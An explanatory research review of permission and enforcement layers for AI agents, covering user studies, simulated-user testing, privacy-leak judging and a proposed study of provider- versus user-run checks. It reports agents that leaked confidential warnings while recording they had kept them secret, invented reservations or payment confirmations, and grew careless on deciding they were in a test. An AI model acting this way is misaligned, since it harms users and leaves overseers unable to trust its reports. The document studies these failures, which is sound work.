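Yan recruited people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry and analysed results from 113 of them. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer handled the actions it considered safe and passed the rest to the user. The third group set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories of action before the day began. Researchers had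 assigned the actions to categories in advance, so the sorting errors described earlier did not affect the results.

| Who decided? | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions during the day | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI reviewer and the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules and the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

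People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustments, their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every action and 14.5 points lower than that of people with the AI reviewer, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also didn't clearly save time, because participants had to set them. Yan expects the rules to save more time over longer periods, since people would set them only once.

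In both groups, most of the unrequested actions that went ahead had been approved by users, so the rules themselves were not the main cause. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, which accounted for 133 of the 148 that went ahead in this group. The AI reviewer also referred all seven unrequested actions to its users, who approved 46% of them.

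Some of the difference arises because people who had chosen "never" for private data weren't asked about it again, so those who were asked were probably more willing to share. But this can't explain all of it, because when everyone is counted, the agent read private messages for 19 of 35 people (54%) who had written rules, compared with 12 of 34 (35%) who decided each action.

All three groups felt similarly in control, so users may be satisfied with a layer even when it protects them badly. Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest one reason. The practitioners often understood agents mainly through what they could see, and users rarely see an action that a layer should have stopped but didn't. The practitioners also wanted to know whether an action could be undone and whether they could reconstruct what had happened, but a blocking rate doesn't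 measure either.

Yan's experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or privacy at risk, so people may have been more permissive than they would be at home. The result also depends on what counts as a mistake. A participant who approves $12 travel insurance may want it, even though the task didn't mention it. Yan separately checked whether the day's outcomes matched the preferences participants had stated beforehand. They matched about three-quarters of the time in the first two groups, and the rule-writers did not do reliably worse than the group with the AI reviewer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people let agents exceed their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they did so against their own wishes.

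### Comparing permission designs with simulated users

Testing every permission design on real people would be slow and expensive. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Janus*, that lets researchers plug different designs into the same agent and compare them automatically. They tested six permission assistants, which involve the user in different ways, in three scenarios. Three kinds of synthetic responder, software that simulates the user, answered the questions.

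Brigham and colleagues found that users' answers to permission questions could make an agent significantly more private and secure. AI assistants could reduce the mental effort of answering, but designers had to allow for permission fatigue as the number of questions grew. No design was best in every situation. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that in the Janus tests a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one.

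Janus tests every design on exactly the same situations, so differences between the results come from the designs. But a synthetic responder gets tired only in the way its programmers specify. It can show what would happen if users began approving everything after a certain number of questions, but finding that number requires testing people. Yan's participants also wrote cautious rules and then approved most of what those rules referred to them, which a programmer might not have thought to simulate. It works well to narrow down the designs with simulations and then test the best ones with people.

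### Who decides what counts as a leak?

Every score depends on someone's judgment of the right answer. In AgentCIScope, that judgment came largely from a language model, GPT-5.4. It wrote the lists of protected facts and judged each fact nine times, three times each as someone very protective of privacy, a pragmatist, and someone fairly unconcerned. Guo and colleagues kept a fact only if all three personas agreed that sharing it would be wrong, and they had a model check the lists against the text of privacy laws. The same model later judged whether the tested agents had leaked protected facts. Guo and colleagues report that human checkers largely agreed with both the lists and the verdicts.

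Requiring the personas to agree makes the verdicts more credible, because most of the leaks are probably ones that even relaxed people would object to. But it also removes the cases on which reasonable people differ, which are the cases soft ethics is about. An agent could score perfectly on such a test and still share things a particular user would want to keep private.

People disagree quite often. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, had 599 people compare pairs of agents' messages and mark which ones leaked sensitive information. Any two people who judged the same message agreed 78.4% of the time. They would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved:

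κ = (0.784 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. If people agree with each other only this much, an AI judge that matches one person's verdicts 80% of the time may match them about as often as another person would. Tamber and colleagues made AI judges more reliable by showing them people's verdicts on other responses to the same request, along with the reasons for those verdicts.

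Baek and colleagues' AI judge did much better. When they reviewed a tenth of the runs by hand, they agreed with it on 99.3% of the criteria in one institute's sample and 95.6% in the other's. However, the judge's questions were easier because they had replaced vague criteria such as "no sensitive information was disclosed" with factual ones such as "no API keys were disclosed in any email" (API keys are passwords that programs use). Factual criteria make the judge reliable because the people who write them make the difficult decision about what is sensitive.

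The remaining disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing secrets, but it read only the problems' titles. The AI judge praised this as an effective safeguard. The human reviewer, whose interpretation seems better, thought the run hadn't tested the agent at all because it never saw the secrets.

A judge also needs to examine the agent's actions rather than the agent's report of them. One of Baek and colleagues' agents noted that it must not tell a customer about internal warnings on the customer's account. It then sent the customer those warnings and recorded that it had kept them confidential. In another run, an agent reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared and added the unconfirmed flights to the user's calendar.

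### When an agent recognises the test

An agent that notices it is being tested might behave better than it would with a real user, inflating its score. Baek and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed. Explicit signs were rare and appeared only in the flight-booking task, where the website was awkward to use.

In those runs the agents became less careful. One decided that the site was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking page, so it invented a reservation and put it in the calendar, reasoning that this was a "demo/test environment". Recognising a test can therefore make a score too low as well as too high. An agent may also suspect a test without writing that in its reasoning, so the true number of such cases could be higher.

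The simulated users could also spoil a test. In one run, the agent reported that it couldn't find a booking, and the model playing the user made up a confirmation number and flight times. Baek and colleagues reduced such errors by giving the simulated users more detailed information about their situation.

Realistic data and working tools make an agent less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can also repeat some tasks in a deliberately artificial version to see whether the agent behaves differently. A deterministic check works the same way whether or not it is being tested, though the agent whose messages it checks may still change its behaviour.

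### A fair test of provider-run and user-run layers

Yan's experiment varied who wrote the policy. One group relied on a reviewer designed by somebody else, and another wrote its own rules. This is close to a comparison of centralised and user-side enforcement, but the same simulated website enforced everything, and no provider had an interest in the outcome. *Guardrails Between Agents* included a dishonest host, but compared it with shared enforcement rather than with a layer under each user's control.

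Designers seldom treat the provider as a possible threat. Of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, only one counted the agent's provider or platform as an adversary, and six had no stated adversary. Tests that assume an honest provider ignore the main argument for user-side enforcement, which is that it can protect users from the provider. Tests can also understate the case for provider-side enforcement by assuming that every user's software is up to date, because outdated software is one of the best arguments for it.

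A fair study would vary separately who writes the policy and who runs the layer. It could give 800 people the same agent and the same checking software, and assign them at random to four groups of 200:

| | Provider's policy | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Layer runs on the provider's servers | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Layer runs on the user's device | Group 3 | Group 4 |

For two weeks, each agent would sell small items, book tables and answer messages, with real money at stake. Researchers would insert one violation among each agent's 200 or so actions, which matches the rate of 5 in 1,000 used above. If the layer caught 90% of the violations in one group and 80% in another, a study with 200 violations per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

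The violations would need to be of several kinds. Some should benefit the provider, for example by steering a buyer towards its paid delivery service. Others should involve a new trick that appears in the second week. The provider can then update its own servers at once, but users have to install the update themselves. A third kind should harm only the buyer, like the false message that Robb was at home.

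Participants would record their preferences beforehand and afterwards review a sample of their agent's actions, knowing all the facts. Their answers would give the researchers a standard for judging whether the agent followed each person's soft ethics. The people who played the buyers would judge the harm to buyers, since the user is a poor judge of that. The researchers would compare how many violations took effect, how many permitted actions the layer stopped, how many tasks the agents completed within policy, and how much time each arrangement took and money it cost. They would also ask participants what their settings allowed, including whether the agent could give a buyer their home address without asking them again.

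The provider's honesty would be the hardest part to simulate realistically. Researchers could script a provider that secretly allows violations that benefit it, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues did with their cheating host. That would show how much damage such a provider could do under each arrangement, but not how likely a real company is to behave that way.
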